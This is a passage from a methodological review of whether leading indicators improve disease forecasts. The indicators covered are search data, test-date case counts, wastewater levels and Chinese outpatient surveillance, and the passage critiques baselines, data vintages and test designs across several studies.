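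The indicators helped most when cases were flat or falling, which limits their value for early warning, and several made forecasts worse when cases were rising by at least 25% a week. The researchers also gave each indicator a "leadingness" score based on its cross-correlations with case rates over a short period. Higher scores were associated with larger gains mainly when cases were falling, and the association was weakest when cases were rising. An apparent lead over cases was therefore a poor guide to whether an indicator would improve forecasts during an upswing.

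The results were similar when the models predicted whether a region would become a *hotspot*, meaning that its cases would grow by at least 25% in a week. Adding indicators improved the predictions overall, but mostly in regions where cases were flat or falling, so an agency would have gained more from avoiding false alarms than from spotting surges earlier.

Only the Google searches improved forecasts on average while cases were rising, but they were also the only indicator without true vintage data, meaning the values available on each forecast date. Google began publishing the series in September 2020, with a delay of at least a week, and the researchers used the final values as if they had arrived immediately. A week's delay would remove much of the warning, so the result is evidence that searches can help predict cases in advance, but not that forecasters could have used them in time.

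### Case reports and hospital admissions

Reported cases could help predict hospital admissions, because people often test positive before they become seriously ill. Reich, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator*, tested this in California and Massachusetts, which published cases both by report date and by approximate test date. Cases by test date correlated most strongly with admissions three days later in Massachusetts (0.87) and four days later in California (0.81). Cases by report date correlated just as strongly in Massachusetts, but with no lead.

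The researchers forecast daily admissions up to 28 days ahead. They compared 56 versions of each model on forecasts made during a validation period from December 2020 to June 2021. They then tested the best version for each type of input over a period that ran until May 2022. The table gives the average WIS for each. Johns Hopkins University compiled the report-date figures for California.

| Data used | California, validation | California, test | Massachusetts, validation | Massachusetts, test |
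|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions only | 124.8 | 130.0 | 19.6 | 26.4 |
| Admissions and cases by report date | 114.1 | 130.2 | 18.6 | 24.1 |
| Admissions and cases by test date | 104.8 | 141.3 | 17.2 | 29.2 |

Adding cases by test date cut the error by 16% and 12% in the validation period, the best result in both states. In the test period it raised the error by 9% and 11%, the worst result in both. Part of this reversal is expected, because the best of 56 versions usually does well partly by luck. The epidemic had also changed by the test period, which included the Delta and Omicron waves, and home tests had become common.

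A few very bad forecasts caused much of the loss in accuracy. On 3 January 2022, shortly before the peak of the Omicron wave in Massachusetts, the model with cases by test date predicted 1,559 admissions for 31 January. The model that used admissions alone predicted 441, and the actual number was 198. Cases had quadrupled in three weeks, and the model extended that growth for another four weeks, to more than 83,000 cases a day. The actual number of cases on 31 January was under 5,000. An indicator with a three-day lead can't reveal a turning point that is still a week away, and a linear model extrapolates more growth when its indicator is growing faster.

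The same extrapolation helped at the start of a wave. On 12 July 2021, when the Delta wave was beginning in California, the model with cases by test date predicted 699 admissions for 9 August and the admissions-only model predicted 458, while the actual number was 976. Over 15 weeks around the Omicron wave in Massachusetts, adding cases by test date improved the forecasts in all but two weeks, but the errors in those two were very large. Whether the indicator helped therefore depends partly on how much harm a large error does, since hospitals that prepared for 1,559 admissions would have wasted staff and beds.

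Reich and colleagues used finalised data throughout, which gave the indicator an advantage it would not have in live forecasting. In real time, test-date case counts tended to be too low for the latest three days in Massachusetts and the latest seven in California. The leads were three and four days respectively, so the delay would have been at least as long as the lead in both states.

The researchers also could not keep the test period entirely unseen. Weekend case reporting had changed between the two periods, and the new runs of zeros ruined some models. After seeing this, they changed the data processing and selected the models again. They acknowledge the risk of overfitting, though a forecaster working at the time would probably have made the same change.

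### Wastewater as an addition to past admissions

Wastewater studies reach conflicting conclusions, and much of the conflict comes from their baselines. *Wastewater surveillance provides 10-days forecasting of COVID-19 hospitalizations* (Hill, Alazawi and colleagues, 2023) covers 56 counties in New York State. *Wastewater-based epidemiology predicts COVID-19-induced weekly new hospital admissions* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) covers 159 counties across the United States. The table compares them with the German study and the Virginia forecasts by Adiga and colleagues.

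| Study | Past admissions in the comparison model | Effect of wastewater on forecasts of admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Hill and colleagues | Only the seven-day average on the day of the wastewater sample | Error 5% to 15% lower |
| Li and colleagues | Yes, but wastewater replaced them | Error 5% to 29% lower |
| German study | Ten weeks of daily values | Error higher in the best model |
| Adiga and colleagues | A rolling window of weekly values | Better in one type of model, but not in another |

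The New York model predicted admissions ten days ahead from test positivity, vaccination, county characteristics and the current number of admissions. Adding wastewater reduced the error at every geographic scale. But the current number alone doesn't show whether admissions are rising or falling, so wastewater may have added only trend information that last week's admissions would have provided equally well. In the statewide model, current admissions had no significant effect on admissions ten days later, which is implausible for such a persistent series. This may be because the model related the logarithm of future admissions to the current number rather than to its logarithm.

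This study also shows why test weeks should come after the training weeks. Hill and colleagues first fitted their model to data from April 2020 to March 2022, leaving out a random 20% of the observations. The model's predictions for those observations had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual values, but for the following months, from March to June 2022, the correlation was only 0.33. All the series were seven-day averages, so each randomly omitted value shared six of its seven days with the value on either side, which made predicting it a weak test of forecasting. The researchers also found that two-week trends in wastewater identified only 56% of the increases in admissions, little better than chance.

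Li and colleagues fitted random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, to data up to May 2022 and tested them on the next eight months. For new admissions, forecasts from wastewater had smaller errors than forecasts from past admissions, and the advantage grew from 8% one week ahead to 29% four weeks ahead. For occupied beds, the wastewater forecasts had larger errors at every horizon. One week ahead, their error for the weekly total was more than twice as large, as one would expect for a number that changes slowly as patients stay on. These results suggest that wastewater could substitute for hospital records that are missing or late. They don't show whether adding wastewater would improve forecasts for an agency that already has the records.

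*Wastewater as an early indicator for short-term forecasting COVID-19 hospitalization in Germany* compared hospitalisation forecasts with and without wastewater data over 68 test weeks. Wastewater correlated most strongly with hospitalisations eight days later, at 0.86, but the same-day correlation was 0.81 and the intervals overlapped. The most accurate forecasts came from an autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) model, which predicts a series from its own past values and past forecast errors after any necessary differencing. Its average error was 4.8% using hospitalisations alone and 5.4% with wastewater added.

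| Model | Error without wastewater | Error with wastewater |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Ridge regression | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Linear regression | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Random forest | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| XGBoost (another method based on decision trees) | 8.7% | 7.3% |

Adding wastewater data cut the random forest's error by 22%, but its forecast was still worse than the ARIMA forecast without wastewater data. The wastewater data probably made up for information that the random forest had failed to extract from past hospitalisations.

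The choice of target also favoured past hospitalisations. The German figures were seven-day averages, so six of the seven days in tomorrow's value were already known. An indicator can improve forecasts of such a target less than forecasts of new admissions in the following week. The study smoothed its wastewater readings using only past data, but it assumed that both series were available in full up to every forecast date. If hospital data arrived late, wastewater would be more useful. A random forest that used wastewater alone had an error of 6.7%, about the same as one that used both series.

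Adiga and colleagues report that wastewater data clearly improved forecasts of weekly admissions in Virginia. They compared a rolling VAR that included smoothed wastewater data with an ARIMA model of past admissions, forecasting up to four weeks ahead. During surges, the VAR's 95% ranges for four weeks ahead contained the outcome 66% of the time, compared with 43% for ARIMA, though well-calibrated ranges would contain it 95% of the time. The VAR also had a lower WIS after the end of the public health emergency, the period on which the study concentrates. It kept some of its advantage when the wastewater data were delayed by one or two weeks, which is good evidence that reporting delays alone would not remove it.

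But it isn't clear that wastewater produced the advantage, because the VAR differed from the ARIMA model in form as well as in data. When the researchers added wastewater to the ARIMA model, its ranges covered 44% of outcomes in surges, about the same as without it, and coverage got worse in declines and plateaus. The VAR's coverage was higher than ARIMA's by 23 percentage points in surges, 18 in plateaus and 17 in declines. If early warning were the main reason, the gain should be much larger in surges than elsewhere. The VAR may simply have produced more realistic ranges. The researchers used the Akaike criterion to choose the ARIMA model's form from a short window, and that criterion tends to overfit short series. A VAR equation without its wastewater terms would have been a better baseline.

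The sample is also smaller than the count of 167 surge forecasts suggests, because they cover only about 28 separate weeks in five regions and the state that contains them. Even with the better model, a third of the outcomes fell outside the 95% ranges, compared with an expected one in twenty.

When the forecast horizon is longer than the lead, a forecaster also needs a forecast of the indicator. If wastewater leads admissions by one week, a forecast of admissions four weeks ahead depends on wastewater levels three weeks from now. In *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data*, Alhassan, Karami and colleagues (2025) used 11 models to make 133 weekly forecasts of US wastewater levels between March 2022 and September 2024, refitting each model to the latest ten weeks of data. ARIMA and generalized additive models were among the best at forecasting one and two weeks ahead in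 most regions. At three and four weeks, combinations of growth-curve models usually did better.

Errors grew quickly with the horizon. Nationally, the best average WIS was 0.35 at one week and 0.65 at four. The study took its data from a single release in October 2024, so forecasts made in real time might have been less accurate. It did not forecast admissions, so it doesn't test whether wastewater improves those forecasts, but it suggests that any benefit will fade as the horizon moves beyond the lead.

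### Outpatients and inpatients in China

Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Pathogen-Specific Temporal Coupling*, ran a lag test and an out-of-sample test on the same 95 weeks of national surveillance data from China. The data ran from November 2024 to September 2026 and covered ten respiratory viruses and the bacterium *Mycoplasma pneumoniae*. For each pathogen, the indicator was the share of outpatients with influenza-like illness who tested positive, and the target was the same share among patients hospitalized with severe respiratory infections.

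The lag test resembled a Granger test. The researchers regressed the weekly change in the hospital series on its own previous four changes, the previous four changes in the outpatient series and a yearly seasonal curve. The outpatient terms were significant for 10 of the 11 pathogens. When the researchers used a bootstrap instead of the theoretical distribution of the test statistic, the terms remained significant for six.

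They then fitted the same regression to the first 52 usable weeks and forecast the change in the following week, adding one week to the training data each time. This gave 38 forecasts per pathogen. The table compares the bootstrap results with the change in one-week forecast error (root mean squared error) when the model included outpatient data. A negative number means the forecasts improved.

| Pathogen | Lag test significant after bootstrap | Change in forecast error |
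|---|---|---|
| Influenza | Yes | −23.8% |
| Respiratory syncytial virus | Yes | −15.5% |
| Rhinovirus | Yes | −13.3% |
| Common human coronaviruses | Yes | 0.0% |
| Human metapneumovirus | Yes | +2.6% |
| Parainfluenza | Yes | +3.2% |
| Enterovirus | No | −11.2% |
| *Mycoplasma pneumoniae* | No | −2.2% |
| SARS-CoV-2 | No | +2.2% |
| Bocavirus | No | +3.5% |
| Adenovirus | No | +5.3% |

Adding outpatient data improved forecasts for only three of the six pathogens with a significant lag test. The common coronaviruses had the strongest relation within the sample, with outpatient data raising the share of variance explained by 45 percentage points. Adding those data did not improve their forecasts.

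None of the five improvements was significant after correction for the number of pathogens tested, and no pathogen's forecasts improved significantly at two or four weeks ahead. Chen and colleagues rightly don't treat this as proof that the outpatient data are useless. For influenza, the mean squared error fell by 42%, but the p-value was 0.27. With 38 forecasts, a few weeks with large errors dominate the average, and the study had fewer than half of the 80 to 100 test weeks that Ashley and Tsang say are typically needed to detect even an idealised improvement of 20%.

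The share of hospital patients who tested positive for influenza peaked in week 50 of 2025, and the influenza forecasts began in week 51. The 24% improvement therefore comes from weeks after the peak, so the test also could not show whether outpatient data would have warned of that winter's rise.
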